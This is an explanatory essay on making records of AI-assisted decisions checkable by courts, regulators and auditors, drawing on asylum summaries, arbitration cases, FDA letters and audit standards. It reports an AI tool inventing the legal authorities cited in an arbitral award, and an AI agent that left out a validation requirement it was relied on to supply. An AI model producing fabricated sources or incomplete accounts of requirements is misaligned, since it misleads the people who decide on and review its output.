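# Records of AI-assisted decisions that can withstand hostile outside review

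## What an outside reviewer has to be able to check

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to help make decisions about people. A model reads a long file or scores an application, and an official, a manager or an arbitrator then decides. Some of these decisions later go to an *outside reviewer*, a person or body, such as an appeal judge or a regulator's inspector, that has the power to check the decision, took no part in making it and has no prior knowledge of the system. The reviewer works from the *decision record*, which is everything the decision-maker kept about that decision and could produce later, including records of the AI system's part in it.

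*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the general aim auditability, meaning that the decisions and actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out chains of actions by itself) must "remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". This is fairly easy to arrange among parties on good terms, but much harder when the reviewer trusts nobody involved in the decision and may want it overturned.

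### A refused disability claim

In an invented case, a woman with a 180-page medical file applies to a benefits agency for a disability payment. The agency's language model condenses the file to two pages. An official reads the summary and signs a letter refusing the claim. The woman appeals. She believes a specialist's letter about her heart condition, on page 112 of the file, would have changed the outcome, and she wants to know whether the official saw it.

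The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, already handles asylum claims in much this way. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that since April 2026 all the ministry's asylum caseworkers have had a tool, built on the model GPT-4o, that summarises interview transcripts. The ministry does not tell claimants when it uses the tool. Its experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and it has refused to release the prompts, the written instructions given to the model. Open Rights Group campaigns against the tools, but its sources are ministers' answers and letters and responses to freedom of information requests. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. Illingworth adds that claimants may correct the record of their interview but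 may not see the summary, which is what the decision-maker reads.

Benefits agencies use similar tools. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports a US congresswoman's statement that some staff handling veterans' claims get incorrect information from the technology. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a small language model to match the condition a claimant types into a form with an official list. An agent then checks the match and decides the claim. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a public register entry from 2025, names the exact model and reports 87% accuracy on 360 sample cases. The logs do not normally capture the typed condition or the match, because claimants may type sensitive details. Staff increased the logging for a few hours to collect test data, then reduced it again. A reviewer could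 therefore identify the model but could not learn from the logs what it returned for a particular claimant.

### Five questions

A tribunal looking at the disability refusal needs answers to five questions:

1. What went into the AI system, and what came out?
2. Which system was it?
3. Who made the decision, and on what grounds?
4. Has anyone changed the record since?
5. Did anyone leave anything out?

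The specialist's letter shows why the tribunal needs both the input and the output. If the agency's scanner skipped page 112, the model never received the letter. If the model received the letter but left it out of the summary, the summarising was at fault, and summaries of other claimants' files may have similar omissions. The tribunal can tell these cases apart only if the record includes the text the model received. The record should also identify the model and its instructions, because the agency may have changed either since the refusal. An instruction to keep summaries to two pages could cause the letter to be omitted, just as a worse model could.

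The official's name on the refusal does not show that the official considered all the evidence. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from June 2026, argues that a human signature does not solve the problem when the tool wrote the text the caseworker read before deciding. It adds that Home Office caseworkers are not required to check that text against the original. The official in the disability case may have been conscientious and still have weighed only two pages of the evidence.

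A reviewer has to check both whether anyone has changed the record and whether anything is missing from it. These are separate questions, although they look like one and people who sell logging software have some interest in treating them that way. *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents one logging design, describes the reviewer's request as "show me the evidence beneath it, in order", with an assurance that nobody changed the record. That request does not cover omissions. Suppose the agency ran the model twice, got a first summary that favoured the claimant, and logged only the second. The log has *integrity*, because every entry is exactly as the agency wrote it, but it lacks *completeness*, because the first run is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two properties and requires anyone who makes a checkable claim about an agent to say who writes each record.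 As Brandes (2026) summarises that work in *Record Sufficiency*, the reason is that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing.

### The reader who wants the decision overturned

A friendly reviewer, such as the agency's own quality team, can fill gaps in the record by asking. If the log does not show that the official opened the medical file, someone telephones her, and she explains that she reads files on paper. The claimant's lawyer cannot make that call, would have little reason to believe the answer, and can use the missing entry to argue that nobody read the file. The agency might lose the whole case over a gap that did no harm in the internal review. Auditing standards already require something similar of working papers, which must make sense to an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work.

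There is some evidence that suspicion is reasonable. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In 87% of their organisations, the systems recorded information automatically, most often to monitor or improve performance. Only 11% of respondents reported a query or challenge from outside about their records, which suggests that most of these records have never faced hostile review. Twenty-three said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less, so I would not read these figures as rates for benefits agencies or courts.

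They do establish that people rewrite records before audits, and a reviewer who knows that will want more than the record-keeper's word.

One form of hostile review is *enforcement review*, a court's examination of an arbitral award. An arbitral award is the decision of a private tribunal that the parties agreed to use, and either party can ask a court to annul, recognise or enforce it. The court looks mainly for serious faults in how the arbitrators proceeded and does not normally decide the dispute again.

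In a *regulatory inspection*, an authority uses its legal powers to examine an organisation's records and systems. The law may require those records to exist before the inspection. For example, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)".

In *appellate review*, which includes judicial review of official decisions, a higher court or tribunal examines a decision mainly on the record from the original proceeding. According to Brandes, US courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones.

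### Logs, hashes, signatures and attestations

A log is a list of events in the order they happened. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". The agency's log might show that the model received the file at 10:02 and returned a summary at 10:03, and that the official entered a refusal at 10:40. Whoever runs the system can usually edit an ordinary log, so by itself the log is the agency's own account of events.

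A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. According to NIST's glossary entry *hash function*, a hash has a fixed length, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to a matching file or find two different files that share one. NIST notes elsewhere in the glossary that changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. If the agency gave the claimant the summary's hash on the day of the refusal, she can compute the hash of the copy produced at the appeal and check whether the two match. But the agency could alter the summary and compute a new hash if it kept the only copy of the original hash. The hash doesn't show whether the summary was accurate in either case.

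A digital signature adds evidence of a file's origin. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to sign the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains. According to NIST's *digital signature*, a properly made signature lets others verify where the data came from, that nobody has altered it, and that the signer cannot plausibly disown it. Strictly, the signature shows that the data came from whoever held the private key, which is how NIST words it, so the last point depends on how well the signer guards that key. If a colleague borrowed the smart card holding an official's key, the signature would still pass the check.

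An attestation is a signed statement by a named person or device that something is so. The official might attest that she read the whole medical file, but a hostile reviewer will trust that statement only as far as they trust her. A device can attest to how a model was run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for scoring grant applications in which the model runs inside a protected part of a processor and the hardware signs evidence about the run. Anyone with that evidence, a list of approved components and the chip maker's certificates can check that the approved model and prompt were loaded and that the output is unaltered. Comparing the evidence with the agency's own copy of the application shows whether the model evaluated the file the applicant submitted. For the disability claim, this design would largely settle which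 model was used and what it received, but not whether the official read anything beyond the summary.

### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) introduced the idea of planning records around a later review of the whole decision process. The paper calls this property reviewability and takes it from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Judges in that field mostly review how a decision was made rather than whether it was right. They ask whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided the appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. A court can examine most of this by looking at the data that went into a model, the output that came back and what the human did with it, without understanding how the model works internally.

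Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages and twelve steps, each with its own records. The last column applies their scheme to the disability claim.

| Stage | Steps | Records | In the disability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Aims and justification, risk assessments, contracts, rights to audit suppliers | Why the agency wanted summaries, and whether anyone foresaw lost evidence |
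| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origins of data, design choices, training settings, test results | Tests of summaries against full medical files |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Procedures, staff training, inputs and outputs, what users saw and did, follow-up | The file as the model received it, the summary, the official's steps, the refusal |
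| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Reasons for audits, findings, remedies, what was released to whom | Earlier checks on summaries, and what the claimant received |

They insist on recording "what actually occurs" at the step they call use, since daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. An agency manual that tells officials to read the medical file is not evidence that a particular official read it. They want the recorded information to be relevant to the particular reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, rather than exhaustive. Indiscriminate logging threatens privacy and can make the important entry hard to find.

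Cobbe and colleagues argue against relying on explanations of the model because much of what goes wrong happens elsewhere. An organisation may use a sound model for an unsuitable purpose, or build a process on a bad assumption, and explaining the model's internal workings will not reveal either problem. Technical explanations also reveal little about what the people did, and they tend to shift the work of finding faults onto the person affected, who has usually had no choice about the system. Cobbe and colleagues still include explanations in the record as one item among many, but they do not address the separate weakness of explanations produced only after the decision.

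The framework is a method for choosing records and leaves their format to later guidance. Brandes proposes a standard for the record of a single decision. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the outcome, see its limits, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes then tested how far software can check records against this standard, using 164 deliberately damaged versions of three invented records. The basic format check caught every version with a required field deleted and none of the others. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule applied and the route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks can catch more of these defects, but a well-formed false record passes all of them, so a reviewer who doubts the agency's honesty needs some evidence that the agency did not write.

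## Enforcement review: courts asked to annul or enforce an arbitral award

An arbitral award can reach an outside reviewer with almost no record of how it was decided. Suppose a company wins an arbitration in Montreal against a firm with assets in Jamaica, then asks a Jamaican court to order payment. Article IV of the treaty on foreign awards, as published by Jamaica's Ministry of Justice, requires the company to supply only the award, the arbitration agreement and any translations. The judge may know nothing about Quebec law or the arbitrator's software, and does not see the arbitrator's notes or drafts unless somebody produces them.

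The treaty is the *New York Convention* (1958), and Article V sets out when a court may refuse enforcement. The party resisting the award has to prove a fault from a closed list:

- the arbitration agreement was invalid
- the party had no proper notice or no chance to present its case
- the award went beyond the dispute submitted
- the tribunal or procedure departed from what the parties had agreed
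- the award is not yet binding, or a court in its home country has annulled it

The court may also refuse on its own initiative if its law does not allow the subject to be arbitrated, or if enforcement would be contrary to its public policy. It may not refuse because the tribunal decided the case wrongly. United Nations guidance describes the Convention as a "ceiling" on court control, so a country may enforce awards more readily than the treaty requires but may not add reasons to refuse.

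Annulment, also called setting aside, is a separate request that the losing party makes to the courts of the seat, the place whose law governs the arbitration. Many countries base their annulment law on the Model Law, a template statute from the UN's trade law commission. Article 34 of the Model Law closely follows the Convention's list. Challenges rarely succeed. In England, a party must show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, and *Successful challenge to arbitral award for serious irregularity*, from the law firm CMS, puts the success rate at 4% by the firm's own count.

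Missing logs normally make an arbitral award harder to challenge, because the challenger has to prove a fault, usually without seeing the arbitrator's files. In the disability appeal, by contrast, the claimant's lawyer could use a missing log entry against the agency.

### Grounds that AI use can engage

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* identifies three grounds on which a party might object to an arbitrator's use of AI.

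| Ground | New York Convention | Model Law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure not as agreed | Article V(1)(d) | Article 34(2)(a)(iv) | The parties banned AI drafting and the arbitrator used it anyway |
| Inability to present one's case | Article V(1)(b) | Article 34(2)(a)(ii) | The model added an argument or a fact that neither party had raised |
| Public policy | Article V(2)(b) | Article 34(2)(b)(ii) | The model, rather than the arbitrator, supplied the core reasoning |

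The procedural ground is easiest to apply when the parties have agreed something about AI. If they have not, the post argues, Article V(1)(d) creates no duty to disclose the use of AI, and complaints about machine-written reasoning belong under the other two grounds. A party that never had the chance to answer an argument has a recognised complaint wherever the argument came from. If the party claims that a model supplied the argument, it still has to show this, and it will have little evidence if the arbitrator does not disclose using one.

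Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* surveys differences in national law. French law lets only a natural person act as arbitrator, so a French court could annul an award that software had in effect decided. Under English law, a party that fails to object in time loses the right to do so unless it could not have found the problem with reasonable diligence. Looking up a citation takes minutes, so a party that misses an opponent's invented case during the arbitration may be unable to object to it later. This bar does not apply when the arbitrator introduces the invented case in the award.

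### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

The first known annulment of an award over an arbitrator's use of AI came from Quebec. The facts come from the Quebec Superior Court's judgment in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (22 April 2026). Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults in care, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority confirmed its refusal in November 2021, but the notice was not sent until August 2024. After a half-day hearing, a sole arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

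Osman and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, asked the court to annul the award. They argued that it offended public policy because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing limitation periods. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court hearing an annulment request considers whether the award's result is compatible with public policy, and an arbitrator's error, even about a mandatory law, is not enough to annul it. In any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract.

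They also argued that the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure by handing part of his decision to a generative AI tool. In his own legal reasoning he relied on five authorities: an article attributed to the scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court decisions and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the case numbers led to unrelated decisions. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. A real case with a similar number concerned a statutory deadline, but the arbitrator's citation was for a contractual one. All the other cases cited in his award came from his summaries of the parties' arguments.

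The health authority pointed out that Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but said this did not settle the matter. Parties who choose an arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten names, are entitled to that person's decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often finds out only while writing that a first impression was wrong. The arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret also keeps outsiders out of the decision. Arbitrators may still use clerks, research assistants and translation, provided they remain responsible for the reasons.

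The judgment refers to no log, prompt or draft, and to no evidence from the arbitrator about how he had worked. The authority argued that without an expert the court could not find that he had used AI. Sheehan answered that civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities (what is more likely than not), and that the citations themselves showed that the cases did not exist. Since every cited case was invented, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. The authority also relied on Canadian immigration rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool, but Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision.

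The judgment barely distinguishes between an arbitrator using unchecked citations from a language model and an arbitrator letting the model decide the case. The five invented authorities are very good evidence that a model produced the citations and that nobody checked them. They are weaker evidence that the model decided the case, since an arbitrator could reach a conclusion alone and then ask a tool for supporting citations.

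Sheehan also had to decide whether the breach mattered, because a formal slip that could not have affected the outcome does not justify annulment. He found the breach probably had a significant effect, since a party could reasonably think a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The Court of Appeal's ruling on notice requirements suggests the claim might have failed anyway. But the arbitrator had described the 90-day limit as a contractual forfeiture of rights, and Sheehan noted that in Quebec a forfeiture must have a basis in legislation. Anyone looking for real cases to support that description might well have noticed the problem.

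Paragraphs 117 to 119 limit the ruling. Wrong references or the arbitrator's use of AI as a drafting tool do not by themselves invalidate an award. If the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue, a court weighing the breach and its effect could uphold the award. Sheehan left open whether the outcome might also differ in an appeal or a judicial review, where a court could uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite a procedural fault.

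Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec ground closely mirrors Article V(1)(d), and that most courts applying that article require a substantial defect or a causal link to the award. The judgment could therefore influence courts elsewhere, although it does not bind them. The judgment also reads the procedural ground more broadly than the earlier post on the same blog, because it treats the arbitrator's personal decision as part of the agreed procedure even where the parties said nothing about AI. In *AI in arbitration* (19 August 2026), Noerr still describes the case as the first known of its kind and expects German courts to reach a similar result. Neither Noerr nor Mayer Brown mentions an appeal.

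### Which records could have saved the award

According to Mayer Brown, the arbitrator has since told the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review* that he drafted the award himself from his own assessment. He then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He said he did not check them because he trusted the service.

If that is true, a few files could have supported it. The most useful would be a complete draft, including his conclusion and reasons, from before he opened the tool. If he kept it only on his own computer, a party could object that he had written or backdated it after the challenge. That objection would fail if he had sent the draft's hash to an arbitral institution on the day he finished it. The prompt and the tool's output would also help, particularly if the prompt asked only for cases supporting propositions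 already in the draft. Comparing the draft with the final award would then show what the tool had contributed.

Such a record would have been fairly strong evidence against the finding of delegation, although a determined opponent could still say that another model had written the early draft. It might also have affected the finding on outcome, because citations added after the arbitrator reached his conclusion did not lead him to it. The Chinook comparison suggests that Sheehan would have given weight to evidence of who made the decision.

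The same record would also have shown the other failure, in which invented cases went into the award without anyone opening them, and no hash or signature could have remedied that. Sheehan's point that a check might have changed the arbitrator's mind would still apply, as would his concern for the parties' confidence in arbitration. A court could have ruled either way, and those defending the award could have relied on the limits in paragraphs 117 and 118.

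A record of checking, by contrast, would have saved the award by changing what went into it. If the arbitrator had had to note, beside each authority, where he found it and which paragraph he was relying on, he would have discovered the problem before he signed. An outsider can also test such a record easily, since a judge in another country can look up the same case. The arbitrator's interview has little value by comparison. He gave it to a journalist after losing, and in it he admits that he failed to check.

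### Detecting AI use without invented cases

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied on AI if the award contained no obvious errors. *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (LaPaglia, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. It asked a federal court in California to annul an award in favour of Valve, which runs the Steam video game store, alleging among other complaints that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

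LaPaglia's evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was circumstantial. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, yet the arbitrator issued his 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year, on the day he was due to leave for the Galápagos. During a break in the hearing, he had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award contained unsourced statements that, according to LaPaglia, nobody had put in evidence, including one about horror elements on the children's games platform Roblox. A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox passage, and it answered that the style suggested AI. According to Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Valve replied that nothing showed the arbitrator had used AI and that people make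 such mistakes too.

The court dismissed LaPaglia's petition to vacate the award for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether his claim was right. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) dates the dismissal to 9 December 2025. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the US arbitration statute does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and that LaPaglia had not met the threshold for an independent basis. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law blog's post on the ruling, calls the claim "iffy", partly because it relied on ChatGPT's opinion.

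That criticism is fair, because a chatbot's guess about a paragraph's style is weak evidence of who wrote it. The unsourced facts are better evidence. They suggest that material from outside the hearing entered the award, though an arbitrator browsing the web could have brought it in just as easily. In this kind of dispute, a log of AI use would help only if the court believed it was complete, since an arbitrator who deleted their prompts would have as little to produce as one who used no AI. A list linking every factual finding to an exhibit or a page of the transcript would be more useful. The judge could check the Roblox sentence against it without finding out who or what drafted the sentence.

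Courts can also find serious borrowing in cases that raise no question about software. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell report in *Arbitration* that in *DJP v DJO* (2025) Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award, nearly half of which repeated earlier awards almost word for word. The copying was discovered because the arbitrations had a respondent in common. Most awards are confidential, so a party without that connection would have had nothing to compare the award with. Lim and colleagues ask whether there are more such awards. The Quebec applicants were better placed because they had access to the databases that exposed the false citations.

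### The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator

In the cases so far, the parties had not agreed to any use of AI. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (together, the AAA-ICDR) launched a pilot in which the parties consent to having an AI system draft the decision. The system was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards. The pilot covers only disputes within a defined scope, and a human arbitrator must review each draft. No national court had tested one of these awards when the Kluwer Arbitration Blog post on enforcement appeared.

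Consent removes much of the argument that succeeded in Quebec, since an arbitrator who uses the system as agreed is following the procedure. The most important documents are then the arbitration agreement, which the winner has to file anyway, and any later consent to the AI system. The human review is harder to document. Neither the blog post nor Mayer Brown describes what records the AAA-ICDR's steps produce. A court would at least want the system's draft, the final award and the reviewer's timestamped changes. If the reviewer changed nothing, those files would not show whether she had read the draft carefully and agreed with it or had simply signed it.

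### Whether an award needs a human author

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) put such questions to three specialists: Federico Ast, founder of the online dispute resolution company Kleros; Sophie Nappert, an arbitrator; and Pietro Ortolani, a professor of digital conflict resolution. Ast and Ortolani note that the New York Convention does not expressly require a human arbitrator. Ortolani adds that many national laws, including Dutch law, do, and that a court at the seat could annul a machine's decision or treat it as non-existent, which would allow courts abroad to refuse to enforce it. Nappert thinks there is a valid argument that a human element is implicit in the Convention. In her view, legal reasoning depends on knowledge, and knowledge has historically required a person who knows.

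Ast and Ortolani differ most usefully on the arbitrator who merely signs a machine's draft. Ast sees this as deception, because the parties were promised a person's judgment and received only a signature. In his view, that already engages Article V(1)(d), just as it would if an intern had written the award. He would ask whether the process matched what the parties were promised. Ortolani compares the machine's role to that of a tribunal secretary, an assistant who sometimes drafts parts of an award, and notes that national authorities differ on how much a secretary may do. He considers the threshold for refusing enforcement very high and thinks much depends on what the arbitrators actually did when they reviewed the draft.

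All three accept that consent can remove many objections. Nappert limits its effect to the grounds in Article V(1), because the parties cannot waive a country's public policy under Article V(2). Ast would respect consent that informed, sophisticated parties gave before the dispute, and would reserve the public policy ground for people who could not understand what they were accepting. Ortolani warns that mandatory rules, possibly including the EU AI Act, may prevent parties from handing the whole decision to a machine. None wants to amend the Convention.

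Ast has a commercial interest in this technology, since Kleros combines blockchain with AI. His test is still the easiest for an outside judge to apply, because it compares what the parties were told with what the arbitrator did, and both can be documented. Nappert's objection is more fundamental. If an award must contain human thought, no record could answer the objection, because even a perfect log of a machine's work would only confirm that the thought was missing.

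### Rules on disclosing AI use

Ast proposes an audit trail for each dispute that discloses the tools used, their purpose, the prompts and the human verification. Noerr lists guidelines on AI from the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce in 2024, and from the AAA-ICDR, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and the Vienna International Arbitral Centre in 2025. The Chartered Institute's guideline makes the arbitrator responsible for "all aspects of an award", whatever part AI played. Reynolds reads the Silicon Valley guidelines as supporting disclosure when AI materially assists with drafting.

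These guidelines do not bind an enforcing court. They gain legal force when the parties adopt them or the tribunal writes them into a procedural order, because ignoring them then departs from the agreed procedure. Noerr advises arbitrators to raise any planned use of AI at the outset and settle its limits with the parties, as they would before appointing a tribunal secretary. Mayer Brown recommends keeping a clear record of how the arbitrator used the tools. Secrecy of deliberations may limit how much of that record the parties can see.

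A useful order would list the permitted tools and tasks, and require the arbitrator to check every authority against a public or commercial database. It would also specify who keeps the prompts and drafts, and when a court may obtain them. Agreeing to such an order carries some risk for the parties, because an arbitrator who uses an unlisted translation tool would be breaking a written rule, and the losing side will cite the breach against the award. In most countries the court would still ask whether the breach was serious or affected the result, so a trivial breach should not lead it to annul the award or refuse enforcement.

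## Regulatory inspection: records that must be ready before anyone asks

A drug manufacturer breaks the law if it keeps no record of how it made a batch, even if nobody has complained about the drug, whereas an arbitrator who keeps no drafts or prompts usually breaks no rule.

An inspector chooses which decisions to examine and does not need a dispute to begin, so an organisation cannot prepare only the files it expects to defend. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the parties argue about a particular decision and start looking for documents once the dispute has begun. An organisation under inspection also has to produce evidence that it complied, whereas a party challenging an award has to prove a fault. Under US drug law, a drug even counts as "adulterated" if the manufacturer's methods or controls fall short of good manufacturing practice (GMP), whatever the drug contains. A firm that cannot show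 it tested a batch therefore gains little by insisting that the batch was clean.

### Following a batch backwards and forwards

In an invented case, a factory fills 40,000 vials with an injectable drug. A camera photographs every vial and an image model marks it acceptable or defective. An operator can overrule the model, and a quality officer signs the release of the batch. An inspector starts from the release and works back:

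1. She picks a batch from the shipping list, so that staff cannot offer her a tidy one.
2. She finds the quality officer's dated signature and the batch record that the officer signed.
3. The batch record lists 322 vials that the model marked defective, 12 of which an operator then accepted. She picks one of the 12.
4. She opens the audit trail, the log of changes to the record, and looks for the model's original result, the operator's name, the time and the reason for the change.
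5. She compares the model version in the log with the version that the factory tested and approved.
6. She opens the photograph and looks for the defect herself.

If the audit trail records only the final "acceptable", nobody can tell that a person overruled the model. An inspector can report that gap without showing that the vial was defective.

When the inspector works backwards from a recorded decision, she finds only the material that supports it. So she also checks the camera, whose counter shows 40,260 photographs for that batch, and follows some of them forward to a result and then to the batch record. If 260 photographs have no result, staff may have been calibrating the camera, or they may have run some vials twice and kept the results they preferred. The factory should already have a record showing which happened.

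Financial auditors use the same two checks. They follow a ledger entry back to an invoice to see whether the entry is genuine, and an invoice forward to the ledger to see whether anything is missing. In the disability case, an inspector working back from the refusal would find a two-page summary that looks complete. She would have to work forward from page 112 of the medical file to find the step at which the specialist's letter was left out. The forward check needs a starting point that the people under inspection could not easily edit, such as the camera's counter or the claimant's own copy of the file.

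### Audit trails in medicines manufacturing

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the main US rule on electronic records in this field, 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records when an operator created, changed or deleted an entry. The trail must work independently of the operator, and a change must not hide what the record held before. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record it describes, and the FDA may read and copy the trail.

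The audit-trail clause was written with human operators in mind. If a model changes a result and no person touches it, it is debatable whether the change is an operator's action, but a careful firm would log it anyway. In 2003 guidance, FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the clause while still enforcing the record-keeping duties in the underlying drug rules. Those rules require, among other things, a batch record that identifies who carried out and who checked each significant step.

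The EU equivalent is Annex 11 of its GMP guide, on computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, firms should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in an audit trail of changes and deletions, and should document the reason for each. A proposed revision strengthens the requirements for audit trails, data integrity and electronic signatures, according to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide Chapter 4, Annex 11 and New Annex 22*. The same package includes a new Annex 22 on AI, which covers testing, performance monitoring, change control and human oversight.

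Neither text is final. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that neither draft had been adopted by August 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, says the inspectors' working group aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The draft ruled out generative AI and large language models for critical manufacturing uses, but GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing this after objections in the consultation and had called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The draft would probably allow the vial-sorting model if it stayed fixed after testing and always gave the same result for the same photograph.

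### FDA's warning letter to Purolea

FDA has already faulted a manufacturer over records that an AI system wrote. In October 2025, the owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, told FDA investigators that she had used AI agents to create the firm's drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. In its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA accepted that a firm may use AI to help write such documents, but cited this one under 21 CFR 211.22(c) because nobody there had reviewed them for accuracy and compliance. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its good manufacturing practice duties.

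The investigators also found that the firm had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process (showing that it reliably produces what it should). The owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her. FDA recorded this as overreliance on AI. If the firm resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for GMP work.

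FDA wanted evidence that a competent person had checked the documents. It did not ask for prompts, model versions or logs of the AI agent. A dated review with corrections would have been better evidence of that check than a perfect transcript of the agent's session. FDA learned of the AI use by asking, whereas the judge in Quebec had to infer it from invented citations.

Purolea is an extreme case, though. The investigators saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. FDA might well have sent the letter even if no AI had been involved, so it is a poor guide to how the agency would treat a well-run factory that reviewed most of its AI-written documents. The letter does show how little weight an inspector gives to assurances. FDA rejected Purolea's response to the investigators' list of observations because it came without supporting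 documents.

### The auditor with no previous connection

Financial auditors keep working papers, a file of what they tested and concluded, which the audit regulator's inspectors can later examine. In the United States, the standard for these papers is AS 1215, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230) or a national version of it.

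Under both standards, the file must enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work, its results and the conclusions. This auditor knows the client's industry but need not know the firm's software. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. If an auditor has a language model read 3,000 leases and flag unusual terms, a file containing only "AI review completed, 14 exceptions resolved" would not meet these requirements. The file would need to show which leases the model received, what it was asked to find, what it flagged, how the auditor resolved each of the 14 exceptions, and what anyone did to check for terms it had missed.

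Under AS 1215, if the file suggests that the auditor skipped a procedure, the auditor must show otherwise with persuasive evidence. An oral explanation is not enough by itself and can only clarify what is already in writing. The same is true under ISA 230. Under these standards, the benefits official's explanation that she reads files on paper would count for almost nothing without written evidence.

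The rules on late additions are just as relevant to AI records. A 2024 PCAOB amendment to AS 1215 cut the time for assembling the final file after the report from 45 days to 14. Under ISA 230, the limit is normally 60 days. After that the auditor may add documents but not remove any. AS 1215 requires each addition to show the date it was added, who prepared it and why it was added, and ISA 230 has similar requirements. An auditor who realises in June that nobody saved the model's output for a March report can therefore rerun the model and file the result, but the file must show that this happened in June. The inspector can decide how much the June output proves about work done in March.

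Allowing late additions as long as they are labelled is a sensible model for AI decision records generally. A ban would encourage people to backdate additions, whereas a reviewer can take a label into account. The weakness is that the audit firm usually runs the filing system that applies the label.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides its duties between *providers*, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, which use it. The logging rules cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

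Article 12's requirement for automatic logging covers the system's whole lifetime. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

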